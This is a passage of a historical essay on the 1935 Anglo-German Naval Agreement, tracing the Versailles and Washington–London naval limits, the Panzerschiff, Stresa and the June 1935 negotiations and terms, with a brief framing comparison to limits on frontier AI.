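# The 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement and bilateral deals with a power outside a limitation regime

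## Naval limits on Germany and on the five great navies, 1919–1934

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, an exchange of notes between the British and German governments on 18 June 1935, let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 percent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement with Germany, still limited the German navy to a small fraction of that size. France and Italy, which had signed the treaty alongside Britain, did not consent to the agreement. Two months earlier, all three countries had jointly declared that they opposed one-sided repudiation of treaties. Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, and by September Britain and Germany were at war.

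The Anglo-German Naval Agreement was a separate deal, meaning one that a member of a limitation regime makes with an outsider without the other members' consent. A limitation regime is a set of agreements by which several powers cap a capability, in this case warship tonnage. An outsider is a power that has the capability, or could soon build it, but is not a party to the regime. Later arms regimes have also had to deal with outsiders, as would any agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The comparison is about the structure of the bargain, not the character of any present government.

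Two sets of naval limits existed before 1935. The victors of the First World War imposed one on Germany in 1919. The countries with the five largest navies negotiated the other among themselves in 1922 and 1930, and Germany had no part in it.

### What Part V allowed Germany

Part V of the Versailles treaty limited Germany's army, navy and air force. Under its naval clauses, Germany could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission. It could have no submarines, not even commercial ones. It could build new warships only to replace these ships, after twenty years for a battleship or cruiser and fifteen for a destroyer or torpedo boat. A replacement could not exceed 10,000 tons for an armoured ship, 6,000 for a light cruiser, 800 for a destroyer or 200 for a torpedo boat. The US State Department later reprinted the naval clauses with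 a commentary, which is on the Office of the Historian's website as *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*.

The Allies also capped the navy at 15,000 men, all volunteers. Officers had to sign on for 25 years and sailors for 12, which kept Germany from building a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through short service.

A quantitative limit caps total tonnage or the number of ships, while a qualitative limit caps the size or guns of an individual ship. Part V had both kinds, allowing Germany six armoured ships of no more than 10,000 tons each. But the article that set the tonnage ceilings gave no figure for gun calibre.

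Christopher Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, points out that the preamble to Part V said its purpose was to make possible a general limitation of the armaments of all nations. When the German delegates objected to disarming alone, the Allies replied that the limits on Germany were first steps towards a general reduction, which the new League of Nations would promote. Every later German government could therefore ask when the other powers meant to disarm.

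### The Washington and London treaties

The five-power limits grew out of a naval race among the victors of the First World War. By 1921 the United States was carrying out a 1916 building programme that would have let its battle fleet overtake Britain's, and Japan was planning a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain could hardly afford to build in response. Its naval spending had fallen from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million two years later, and according to Hall, the cabinet turned to limitation largely because it offered a way to avoid unpleasant decisions. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, startled the delegates by listing specific ships to scrap or cancel, thirty of them American.

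The resulting treaty of February 1922 dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried a fleet's heaviest guns. Article IV, as reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the British Empire and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits are usually given as the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the figure for France and Italy is closer to 1.67. The treaty set separate totals for aircraft carriers. The powers also agreed, with a few exceptions, to lay down no new capital ships for ten years.

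The negotiators needed a common measure of tonnage to make such totals comparable. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. For all future building, they defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. A capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or mount guns above 16 inches.

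The treaty set no total tonnage limits for ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had argued that Britain's colonies and trade routes determined how many cruisers it needed, whatever other navies had. France resisted such limits for similar reasons.

Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap at London in April 1930. Their treaty (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines by type and extended the pause in capital ship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept these caps. The table shows the British limits for the end of 1936 beside the fleet that Part V allowed Germany. The British capital ship figure is calculated from Hansard (1935), the record of parliamentary debates, where the First Lord of the Admiralty,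 Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, put 35 percent of it at 166,163 tons. The German figures are the permitted number of ships multiplied by the largest permitted size.

| Ship type | British Commonwealth, end of 1936 (tons) | Germany under Part V (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (for Germany, armoured ships) | 474,750 | 60,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | none |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 146,800 | none |
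| Cruisers with smaller guns | 192,200 | 36,000 |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 150,000 | 12,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | none |
| Total | 1,151,450 | 108,000 |

On paper, then, a completely renewed German navy would have come to a little over 9 percent of the British one.

The London treaty also had an escalator clause, Article 21, which let a party exceed its limits if new ships built by a power outside the three-power caps threatened it. It would notify the other two parties, give its reasons and build what it thought necessary, and the others could then increase in proportion. France, Italy and Germany were all outside the caps. The three parties' limits therefore depended on the restraint of countries that had not accepted them.

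### Germany as an outsider, and the French quota

Harding's administration invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to the naval talks of 1921, but not Germany or Soviet Russia. There seemed little reason to offer Germany a quota, because German crews had scuttled most of the wartime fleet at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, in June 1919, and Part V of the Treaty of Versailles restricted the navy Germany had left. The State Department estimated that the Washington and London treaties governed the ratios among roughly nine tenths of the world's naval armament, so leaving out the two countries seemed to matter little.

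Germany had no obligations under the Washington treaty. The parties had promised not to build oversized warships for other countries in their own yards, but Germany had yards of its own. Only Part V of the Treaty of Versailles limited the size of its fleet, so if Part V lapsed or lost its force, Germany would be legally free to build as large a fleet as it could afford.

France had the most to lose from that. It had accepted its 175,000 tons reluctantly. Its delegation asked for 350,000, more than Japan was getting, and gave way after Hughes bypassed the delegates and appealed to Aristide Briand, the prime minister. Even then France would not accept the same ratio for cruisers and submarines, according to a cable of 20 December 1921 in *France Accepts Ratio*, from Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive. Hall recounts French objections about colonies, long trade routes and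 the slight of ranking level with Italy.

There was hardly any need to mention Germany while it had six obsolete battleships, but the French quota made sense only if Germany stayed that weak. *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, a history of French naval policy between the wars, says that France aimed for a fleet equal to the German and Italian fleets combined. Since Italy already had the same capital ship allowance as France, that aim required Germany to have next to nothing. A German allowance of 35 percent of Britain's would be slightly larger than the third that France had accepted.

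In June 1935, French politicians openly linked the naval ratios to the peace treaty's limits on Germany. *The Times*, in a report preserved in Papers Past, understood the French government to hold that Britain had no authority to accept a German percentage contrary to the peace treaty, and that France was therefore no longer bound by the ratios. *Bigger French Fleet*, also in Papers Past, reported that the naval committee of the Chamber of Deputies unanimously took a similar position a week later. By then France had an interest in finding such a link, so these statements are weaker evidence than the tonnages of what its negotiators thought in 1922.

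### The Panzerschiff

The two sets of limits first came into conflict over a ship that Germany was entitled to build. When its old battleships came due for replacement, the navy designed the Panzerschiff, or armoured ship, and launched the first, the *Deutschland*, in 1931. The designers saved weight through measures such as a welded hull and diesel engines, and mounted six 11-inch guns on a ship of nominally 10,000 tons, though its real displacement was somewhat higher. The British press called it a pocket battleship. Its striking power was "comparable to that of a battleship", according to commentary published by the Office of the Historian.

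None of the Washington powers had a ship like Germany's Deutschland class, which carried 11-inch guns on a 10,000-ton hull. Under the Washington treaty, a cruiser of 10,000 tons could carry 8-inch guns at most. A ship of that size with 11-inch guns would have counted as a capital ship and used up limited tonnage that was better kept for ships of 35,000 tons. Germany could build nothing bigger than 10,000 tons, so its designers put the heaviest guns they could on a hull of that size.

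The resulting ship could make at least 26 knots and cruise for 10,000 nautical miles, which suited it to raiding merchant shipping. Most battleships had heavier guns but were too slow to catch it, and the treaty cruisers that could catch it were badly outgunned. In the British fleet, only the battlecruisers *Hood*, *Renown* and *Repulse* were both faster and more heavily armed. Britain had scrapped a fourth, *Tiger*, under the London treaty.

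France responded to the *Deutschland* with the *Dunkerque* and later the *Strasbourg*, fast battleships of about 26,000 tons with 13-inch guns. The London treaty allowed this because it exempted some French and Italian replacement ships from the building pause. In February 1934 Germany responded to French building by laying down two larger Panzerschiffe of 20,000 tons, twice the Versailles ceiling, but stopped work on them in July. By March 1935 the British government was conceding in Parliament that France would be within its rights to lay down a battleship of the full 35,000 tons (Hansard 1935). France was also concerned about Italy, so the *Deutschland* was not the only cause of all this, but it helped restart competition in the class of ship that the Washington powers had tried hardest to control.

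In June 1935 a member of Parliament still had to ask whether the *Deutschland* and its sister ships were battleships or cruisers. Eyres Monsell replied that they were capital ships under the Washington definitions and would remain so under the ones Britain had proposed for a future treaty. Hall concludes that the breakdown of the Washington and London system showed the weakness of arms limits that are "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The *Deutschland* class exposed both faults, since Germany was outside the system and the ships fell between the types it recognised.

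### Geneva and Tokyo, 1932–1934

The League's disarmament conference, which was to negotiate the general reduction promised in 1919, opened at Geneva on 2 February 1932 with 59 states due to take part. The naval chapter of its draft convention borrowed the principles of the Washington and London treaties. Delegates did not expect naval questions to be the hardest, and land armaments divided them far more deeply. The German delegates demanded equality of rights, meaning that the other powers should either come down to Germany's level or let Germany rise towards theirs. The French wanted Part V kept unchanged for their security.

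Germany left the Geneva disarmament conference in September 1932. To bring it back, Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed with it that December on a formula that granted Germany equality of rights within a system providing security for all nations. The formula set no tonnages or dates. France could treat security as a condition that Germany had yet to meet, while Germany could treat equality as a promise already given. The powers had nonetheless accepted in principle that something would replace Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, some weeks before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

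In October 1933 Germany left the conference again, this time for good. Part V was still law, but the governments that had agreed it should be replaced no longer had a forum that included Germany in which to decide on a replacement.

The limits on the five great navies began to fail in December 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American capital ship figure in 1921. Its chief delegate settled for 60 in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would build no new bases in much of the western Pacific, and many Japanese officers found the lower ratio humiliating. Under Article XXIII, two years' notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. The London treaty expired by its own terms on the same day.

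All limits on the great navies would expire at the end of 1936 unless the powers agreed on new ones. Both treaties provided for a further conference of their parties, which met in London in December 1935. Japan soon left it. Germany was not a party to either treaty and had no right to a seat, although its future fleet now mattered to British planning.

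## Why Britain chose a separate deal with Germany, 1933 to May 1935

Germany had no seat at the coming naval conference, but in November 1934 it told Britain how large a fleet it wanted. Hitler hoped a deal between the two countries would win British goodwill, or at least neutrality, while Germany expanded on the continent. British ministers had decided not to fight to keep Germany disarmed, and they preferred a German fleet of known size to one of unknown size.

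### Hitler, Raeder and the figure of 35 percent

Hitler had written about such a bargain in the 1920s. In *Mein Kampf* and an unpublished sequel, he blamed the Kaiser's governments for needlessly making an enemy of Britain by challenging it at sea and in the colonies. He wanted Germany to give up its naval and colonial ambitions. He expected Britain, which he counted as a fellow "Aryan" power, to then side with Germany against France and the Soviet Union and let Germany conquer land in Eastern Europe. A naval pact would be the first step.

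All of this was public at the time. The New Republic's contemporary article *Britain Veers Toward Germany* traced the German negotiators' accommodating manner in London to *Mein Kampf*. It considered their cleverest move to be defining German strength as a percentage of British strength, because a larger quota for Britain would then mean a larger one for Germany, giving the two countries the same interests at any later conference.

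Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, wanted parity with France. In 1933 he advised Hitler to aim for a fleet of three aircraft carriers, eight Panzerschiffe, 18 cruisers, 48 destroyers and 74 submarines by 1948. Hitler, however, spoke from April 1933 of having one third of Britain's tonnage. In November 1934 Germany gave Britain a figure of 35 percent. According to Maiolo (1998), in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39*, the Germans made this small increase because they found "one third, except in cruisers, destroyers and submarines" too clumsy a way to state their aim. Raeder still thought the ratio too low, but Hitler overruled him.

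The two men were closer than this suggests, at least on battleships. Thirty-five percent of the British capital ship allowance came to 183,750 tons, slightly more than France had. Raeder would therefore get his parity with France in the largest ships, although Germany would remain behind in total tonnage.

How long Hitler meant to keep to the limit is less clear. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, argues that he saw the agreement as a step towards a permanent alliance with Britain, which never came. But according to the commentary to *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty* on GHDI, a website of German historical documents, Hitler assured Raeder before the end of June 1935 that Germany would eventually bring its navy to full strength and use it against Britain. When the German government denounced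 the agreement in April 1939, it claimed that it had made its offer in the firm conviction that another war with Britain was impossible. The British reply quotes this claim (*Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*, 1939, on the Second World War history site WW2DB). The claim is poor evidence of Germany's motives in 1935, because the government made it to justify leaving the agreement.

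Hitler did not need to settle the question in 1935. German yards would need years to build up to 35 percent, so the ceiling would constrain him little in the meantime, while Britain's agreement to it would immediately free Germany from the limits the victors had imposed. Hoerber quotes the German guidelines for the preliminary naval talks, which aimed for equality with other navies in every type of ship. That equality would mean the end of the naval clauses of Part V.

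### The Admiralty's case for a limit

The Royal Navy had fewer ships than its admirals wanted, and Britain had limited capacity to build more. The Washington and London treaties had cut naval orders, the Depression made things worse, and by the early 1930s much of the British shipbuilding industry had collapsed. Even heavy government spending could not have revived it quickly. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, came to value limits on possible enemies' fleets partly because it could not count on outbuilding them.

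Britain most feared fighting Germany in Europe and Japan in Asia at the same time. The Admiralty told the Cabinet that it could not face both, according to *Britain, France, the Germans, continental wars and the perils of diplomacy* (2015), on the school history blog RGS History. Under the Washington ratios, Japan's allowance of capital ships was 60 percent of Britain's. If Germany had 35 percent, the two together would have 95 percent, and Britain could just match them, provided it needed no battleships anywhere else. If Germany had 50 percent, Britain could not match them. The limit on Japan would hold only until the end of 1936.

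The Admiralty described 35 percent as the most it could accept for any European power, though it would have preferred less. It also judged that Germany could not build a fleet of that size before 1942.

Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, the professional head of the navy from 1933, cared about the design of German ships as well as their number. He wanted treaties that sorted warships into standard types and discouraged technical surprises, which British yards might be unable to match. The Panzerschiff was the kind of surprise he had in mind, and the Admiralty was willing to make concessions to be rid of it. In March 1932, ten months before Hitler took office, the Admiralty was already saying that Germany had a moral right to some relaxation of the Versailles treaty, and it repeated this in the spring of 1933.

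In December 1934 Captain Edward King, the director of the navy's Plans Division, concluded that the German fleet most dangerous to Britain would be one built for *Kreuzerkrieg*, or cruiser warfare, in which groups of Panzerschiffe, cruisers and submarines attacked merchant shipping. Britain depended on that shipping and would have to protect it across several oceans against an enemy that could choose where to strike. King thought a balanced fleet, with ship types in roughly the same proportions as the British, would be the least dangerous and the easiest to defeat. At 35 percent of British tonnage, such a fleet would face almost three times its own tonnage in every type.

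King's study gave the Admiralty a reason to welcome German battleships. Every 35,000-ton battleship that Germany built would use up steel, money and dockyard space that might otherwise go into raiders. The argument had a gap, however. A ratio for the fleet as a whole does not make a navy balanced, because a country can spend its whole allowance on the ships its rival fears most. Britain would need separate ratios for each type, or would have to trust that German admirals wanted a fleet like its own. (How far Germany's actual building bore King out is a matter for the years after 1935.)

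Maiolo defends the naval staff's reasoning as more rational than earlier historians had allowed. The reasoning was coherent, but if the estimate of 1942 was right, Germany could not reach 35 percent for seven years, and the cap on total tonnage would restrain nothing in that time. Britain stood to gain a firm number for its planning and some influence over the types of ship Germany built, both at once. In exchange, it would immediately have to recognise a German right to rearm at sea.

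### The Foreign Office and the fate of Part V

British diplomats had doubted for years that the limits on Germany could last, but they were much less sure what Hitler would do without them. Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, visited Germany in August 1933. He came home unsure whether Hitler was still the man who had written *Mein Kampf* and was using peaceful language to gain time to arm, or had been sobered by holding office.

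The failure of the Geneva conference hardened British opinion against France more than against Germany. In April 1934 the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, rejected the latest German offer and declared that France would look after its own security. Many people in London blamed French stubbornness for the breakdown, even though the German government had been making proposals that it expected France to refuse. British ministers were now determined not to miss another chance of agreement because of French objections.

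A Foreign Office memorandum of March 1934 had already described Part V as "for practical purposes, dead". It compared Part V to a corpse that would poison European politics if left unburied, and advised burying it while Hitler was still willing to give something in return. Germany was rearming anyway, so Britain could offer only to make the rearmament legal, and it could bargain with that offer only as long as Germany still wanted legality.

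The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, made the case for legalising German rearmament to a secret Cabinet committee in December 1934. He argued that Britain should certainly refuse if refusing would prevent rearmament, but the government had ruled out war for that purpose and he saw no other means of prevention. He also warned that Germany's wish for respectability might fade once it found that it could break the treaty without suffering for it. In January 1935 he told King George V that Germany could either go on rearming without any regulation, or get recognition of its rights, accept some agreed limits and rejoin the other powers. He had no doubt that the second course was wiser.

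Simon's argument was strong if one accepted its premise that Britain could do nothing between going to war and giving its consent. The French did not. Their approach, as RGS History describes it, amounted to rebuilding the alliance that had beaten Germany in the First World War. France and its partners could also withhold recognition, threaten economic penalties and rearm together. None of this was certain to work, and Italy and the Soviet Union were doubtful allies. But Simon left these options out, and without them a deal on almost any terms would look better than no deal.

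In December 1934 ministers still expected substantial concessions in return for ending Part V. They wanted Germany to return to both the League of Nations and the disarmament conference. Hoerber treats the naval agreement as part of a wider British effort to limit navies by treaty and bring Germany back among the European powers as an equal. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, describes it as both another attempt at naval arms control and an important first step in appeasement, the policy of meeting German grievances by concession. Over the six months after December 1934, Britain changed how much it asked for in return.

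### The London declaration and Germany's answer

British and French ministers met in London from 1 to 3 February 1935 and issued a joint declaration. Berber's *Locarno* (1936) reprints the English text. The collection appeared in Nazi Germany with a preface by Joachim von Ribbentrop, who led the German side in the naval talks, but it takes this document from a British government paper.

The two governments agreed that Germany could not change its treaty obligations on armaments by unilateral action. They offered a "general settlement freely negotiated" instead, with several parts:

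- pacts of mutual assistance in Eastern Europe, and an arrangement for Central Europe that would protect Austria's independence;
- agreements on armaments generally, which in Germany's case would replace Part V;
- Germany's return to active membership of the League.

The declaration tied the arms agreements to the security pacts with the word "simultaneously", so Germany would be released from Part V only when its neighbours received the new guarantees. Britain and France treated only an air pact as more urgent, and made no such exception for navies. They proposed to invite Germany, Italy and Belgium to prompt discussions of the air pact, under which the five countries would help any one of them that suffered an unprovoked air attack.

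Germany replied on 14 February that it welcomed the air pact but wanted separate conversations with the governments concerned before any general negotiation, and it invited Britain to begin. Britain wrote back on 21 February to make sure the talks would cover everything in the London declaration. Germany agreed the next day, and Simon prepared to go to Berlin.

Then the British government published a White Paper that cited German rearmament as a reason for higher defence spending. Hitler took offence, announced that he had a cold and postponed the visit. On 9 March Germany told foreign air attachés that it had an air force, which Part V forbade. On 16 March, a day after France decided to extend its term of military service, Hitler brought back conscription and set the army's peacetime strength at 36 divisions.

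Britain protested on 18 March. In its note, which Berber also reprints, the government complained that Germany had announced forces far larger than anyone had suggested before, and had done so while negotiations were pending. The government ended by asking whether Germany still wanted the visit. France and Italy sent their own protests three days later and took a harder line on how to proceed. France would not accept, in any negotiation, decisions that Germany had taken in breach of its obligations, and Italy would not simply accept them as established facts.

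Simon and Anthony Eden, the Lord Privy Seal, saw Hitler in Berlin on 25 and 26 March. Germany had repudiated the limits on its army ten days earlier, and Hitler now told them that he would reject the naval limits too, but that he was prepared to discuss a treaty on the size of the German fleet. Sir Lambert Ward, a junior member of the government, later told the Commons that during the visit the British had invited Germany to informal talks in London on its future naval needs (*Talks Postponed*, Papers Past). Britain had therefore opened a separate naval channel to Germany more than two weeks before it met France and Italy at Stresa.

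The British also wanted to keep that channel open because ministers were preoccupied with the danger that German bombers might destroy London, and they hoped a naval agreement would lead to the air pact.

### Stresa and Geneva, April 1935

France appealed to the League over German rearmament on 9 April. In the appeal, excerpted on ibiblio, the French government asked whether security pacts were still worth negotiating if a country that broke a treaty risked nothing worse than moral disapproval.

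Two days later the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, in northern Italy. In their one-sentence final declaration of 14 April, which Berber reprints, they said they would oppose "by all practicable means" any one-sided repudiation of treaties that might endanger peace in Europe. They would act in "close and cordial collaboration" to that end. This short-lived common position became known as the Stresa Front.

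The wording committed the three governments to no particular action, and the phrase about endangering peace left room to argue that a given breach did not qualify. Papers Past's *Repudiation of Treaties* carries a report by the *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent that France sought a more specific British assurance that the powers would apply sanctions in future. The delegations agreed instead to recommend that the League appoint a committee to study the question.

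In a longer joint resolution, they also committed to continue along the lines of the February declaration. They recalled that a freely negotiated agreement with Germany was to replace the relevant clauses of Part V, and regretted that Germany had tried to replace them by repudiation. They said the size of the German programme had undermined the figures behind earlier disarmament plans, but they still wished to join in every practicable effort to limit armaments. On the air pact, they provided for "bilateral agreements which might accompany it", but they included no comparable provision for navies.

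Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, told the Commons on 17 April that many people had expected Britain to take on new commitments at Stresa, and "We have assumed none," according to Hansard. He said Britain had condemned Germany's action but had "kept the door open" for it to join a system of collective security. He also described Britain, France and Italy as a combination pledged to keep together. His government thus presented Stresa both as solidarity with France and Italy and as freedom to keep dealing with Germany. Those two aims were compatible only as long as Britain dealt with Germany jointly with the other two powers, or at least with their consent.

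On the same day the League Council, which included Britain, adopted a stricter text. The Council affirmed that no power could free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. It declared that Germany had failed in its duty, and invited the governments behind the February plan to continue their negotiations within the framework of the League. A committee would propose economic and financial measures against any state that in future endangered peace by repudiating its obligations, but the Council imposed no penalty for what Germany had already done. Germany protested on 20 April that the Council's members had no right to judge it.

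### Twelve submarines and the offer of 21 May

On 25 April a German naval officer, Captain Leopold Bürkner, told the British naval attaché in Berlin that Germany had laid down twelve submarines of 250 tons each at Kiel. Part V banned all submarines. Germany had now broken the naval limits too, and admitted it eight days after the League's resolution.

Britain responded by pressing on with the talks. On 26 April the government announced in London that German naval experts would arrive shortly for informal discussions, according to the US State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*. Simon told the Commons about the submarines on 29 April. Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member, asked whether a conference would be useful in the circumstances, but got no reply. On 2 May MacDonald told the House that his government meant to reach a naval pact to regulate the growth of the German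 fleet.

Hitler delayed the talks with the British. The *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent, whose report is also in Papers Past, learned that Hitler planned a major statement on foreign policy around the middle of May and did not want a delegation to go to London before then. By speaking first, Hitler could present his figure to the public as a German offer, and any British counter-proposal would look like a rejection.

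Hitler spoke to the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 21 May, in a speech that Berber prints from the Nazi party newspaper. He rejected the League's resolution and said Germany could not return to the League until it had full legal equality there. He said Germany renounced the articles of the Versailles treaty that discriminated against it, but would keep every treaty it had signed voluntarily. It would not accept mutual assistance pacts, though it offered its neighbours non-aggression pacts.

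Hitler made the naval offer in the eighth of his speech's thirteen points. Germany would limit its fleet to 35 percent of the British navy, which he said would leave it 15 percent below the French fleet in total tonnage. He called this demand "final and abiding" and said Germany had neither the intention nor the means to enter a new naval rivalry. He recognised that the British Empire had a vital need for dominance at sea, and in the same sentence claimed a corresponding right for Germany to protect its position on the continent. Elsewhere in the speech he agreed to any international limit on the size and guns of warships, and even to the abolition of submarines if all countries gave them up.

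The Commons debated defence the next day. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, promised that the government would do its utmost to bring about international agreement "in every direction that is possible" (Hansard, *Defence Policy*, 1935). The debate was chiefly about air power, and he turned to Hitler's offer on that subject. The Cabinet, meanwhile, decided to take up the naval offer. Sir Eric Phipps, the ambassador in Berlin, had advised it not to miss the chance because of French short-sightedness. Chatfield thought opposing the offer would be unwise, but was less certain how the French would react.

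By taking it up, Britain departed from the February declaration, under which a general settlement was to replace Part V and Germany was also to accept security pacts and rejoin the League. Hitler had just refused mutual assistance and made his return to the League conditional. A naval deal would release Germany from one section of Part V without requiring it to join the pacts or return to the League.

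The conflict with the League's resolution was just as direct. If a change to the Versailles treaty required the consent of the other contracting parties, Britain could not give that consent on behalf of France and Italy. The Stresa declaration is a weaker basis for the charge of bad faith, although critics cite it most often. Read narrowly, it committed Britain to oppose German repudiation, and British ministers could reply that they were limiting a breach they had been unable to prevent. They had also promised at Stresa to support every practicable effort at arms limitation. But a private bargain over a shared treaty is hard to reconcile with a promise of close and cordial collaboration.

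The practical defence of the decision was that the offer might not come again. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) welcomed the finished agreement on these grounds, arguing that whenever the powers had ignored a German offer of limitation, the next one had been higher. The German army's 36 divisions of March 1935 support this argument, since they exceeded anything in the earlier negotiations. The naval figures do not support it, because Hitler had spoken of one third of the British fleet in April 1933 and was asking for only 35 percent two years later.

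## The negotiations and the terms of June 1935

Hitler chose Joachim von Ribbentrop to turn the offer of 21 May into an agreement. Ribbentrop was a former champagne salesman with no diplomatic training, who ran his own foreign policy bureau in competition with the German Foreign Office. De Witt, in *Joachim von Ribbentrop*, recounts that the ambassador in London, Leopold von Hoesch, did not believe Britain would accept 35 percent. When the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, passed this on, Hitler shouted that he knew one man who did believe in it. Neurath let Ribbentrop go because he expected his rival to fail and lose standing with Hitler. Ribbentrop took his instructions directly from Hitler, and Hoesch had no part in the talks.

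### Ribbentrop's condition

The delegation reached London on Sunday 2 June. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *German Delegation* (1935), Ribbentrop was to meet MacDonald on Monday and then call on Eyres Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty. Talks were to begin on Tuesday, and Simon was to attend the first meeting.

At that meeting, on 4 June, Ribbentrop opened by saying that Britain must accept the 35:100 ratio as fixed before the delegations discussed anything else. He wanted an answer by the weekend. Otherwise, he said, his delegation would go home and Germany would build whatever fleet it liked. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, whose memoirs de Witt quotes, remembered Ribbentrop saying that without immediate acceptance there was "no point at all in continuing these negotiations". Simon, visibly angry, replied that it was not usual to set such conditions at the start of a negotiation,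 and walked out.

Eyres Monsell gave the Commons a politer account on 21 June (Hansard, 1935). He said the Germans had asked at the outset for a definite answer on the ratio and had made clear that the rest of the talks would depend on it. He left out the threat, but in his account, as in Schmidt's, Britain had to concede the ratio before it could bargain over the details.

The British delegation changed its mind within a day, and on 5 June it advised the Cabinet to accept the offer "while it is still open". It argued that if Britain refused, Hitler would withdraw the offer and Germany would try to build beyond 35 percent. The same day, Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval expert, met Ribbentrop's deputy, Admiral Karlgeorg Schuster. Schuster conceded that the two sides would measure the ratio in tons, relative to British tonnage in the various types of ship. The Cabinet accepted the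 ratio that afternoon, and Ribbentrop learned of the decision by evening.

Ribbentrop set the deadline, and nothing in the naval situation required it. If the Admiralty was right that Germany could not reach 35 percent before 1942, it could not have carried out a threat to exceed that figure before then either. Britain had time to put the offer to France and Italy first.

The Admiralty was already holding separate talks with several naval powers to prepare for a general conference, and it treated the results as provisional. In a Commons debate on 22 July, recorded in Hansard, Winston Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, said he did not see why Britain could not likewise have told Germany that 35 percent would be satisfactory if everything else fitted in. Eyres Monsell had argued earlier in the debate that nothing would have been done if Britain had waited to settle everything together.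 He also asked what his critics would have done if Germany had demanded 50 percent, or 100.

### Two weeks of detail

The delegations held their fourth meeting on 6 June and their seventh on 18 June, according to Hoerber's references to the British minutes. In between, Stanley Baldwin succeeded MacDonald as prime minister, and Sir Samuel Hoare replaced Simon at the Foreign Office. Ribbentrop went back to Germany and saw Hitler at the weekend, then flew to Berchtesgaden on 12 June to see him again and returned to London the next day. Hoare received him on the 14th, according to Papers Past's *Naval Talks*, and the delegations moved on to technical questions.

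By then, newspapers were reporting several British conditions. The Southland Times' *Naval Claim* (1935) relayed a *Daily Herald* story that Britain had agreed to 35 percent, provided that the ratio applied to each type of ship, Germany spread its building over a number of years, and the other naval powers approved. A report from Berlin, *Basis of Naval Agreement*, also mentioned the ratio by type and a German promise not to speed up building. It added that only ships below the age limits in the naval treaties would count.

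The final text included only one of these conditions, the ratio by type, and qualified it. The reports may have described what British officials hoped for. Eyres Monsell later said that the British had done their best to persuade Germany to build at a moderate rate, which suggests that they asked for a promise and did not get one. Requiring the other powers' approval would have turned the separate deal into a proposal to them.

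A French note reached London on the morning of 18 June, a few hours before Hoare and Ribbentrop signed the agreement. Seymour Cocks, a Labour MP, told the Commons that the note objected to the agreement and asked for further discussion, and that a change of government in Paris had delayed it.

The delegations continued talking until 22 June and exchanged information about their building plans. When Cocks asked whether Hitler had received figures that the government was withholding from the Commons, Eyres Monsell replied that Britain had to give a hypothetical programme to every country it held talks with. He said that publishing the figures would ruin any chance of a naval conference (Hansard, 22 July).

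### The notes of 18 June, clause by clause

The agreement consists of two letters. In the first, the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Hoare accepted the German proposal and summarised seven "explanations" of how it would work, lettered (a) to (g). In the second, Ribbentrop confirmed that Hoare had stated the proposal correctly. Both men called the agreement "permanent and definite" from the day they exchanged the letters, so it took effect before Parliament had debated it. Neither letter limits the British fleet or mentions the Treaty of Versailles, whose naval clauses the two governments were setting aside.

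Clause (a) permanently limited the total tonnage of the German fleet to 35 percent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The calculation would use the Commonwealth's treaty tonnage as long as treaties limited it, and its actual tonnage if they lapsed. The ratio therefore counted the ships of Dominions such as Australia, but George Hall, who opened the July debate for Labour, understood that the government had not consulted the Dominions.

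Clause (b) covers a future general naval treaty. Japan would no longer accept a fixed ratio, and by July Eyres Monsell was telling the Commons that Britain had given up the principle of ratios for future treaties and was instead asking each power what fleet it intended to have in 1942. Germany agreed not to insist on writing 35:100 into a general treaty without ratios, provided the treaty gave it "full guarantees that this ratio can be maintained". This made 35 percent an entitlement as well as a ceiling. Britain could not sign a general treaty that left Germany less without going back on its note, although the other powers at the conference would have had no say in the figure.

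Under clause (c), Germany would keep to the ratio "in all circumstances", whatever other powers built. Britain valued this promise highly because France and the Soviet Union might both enlarge their fleets, and Germany could not cite their ships as grounds for exceeding 35 percent. Eyres Monsell argued that the promise would help other powers too, since they could build without setting off a German response.

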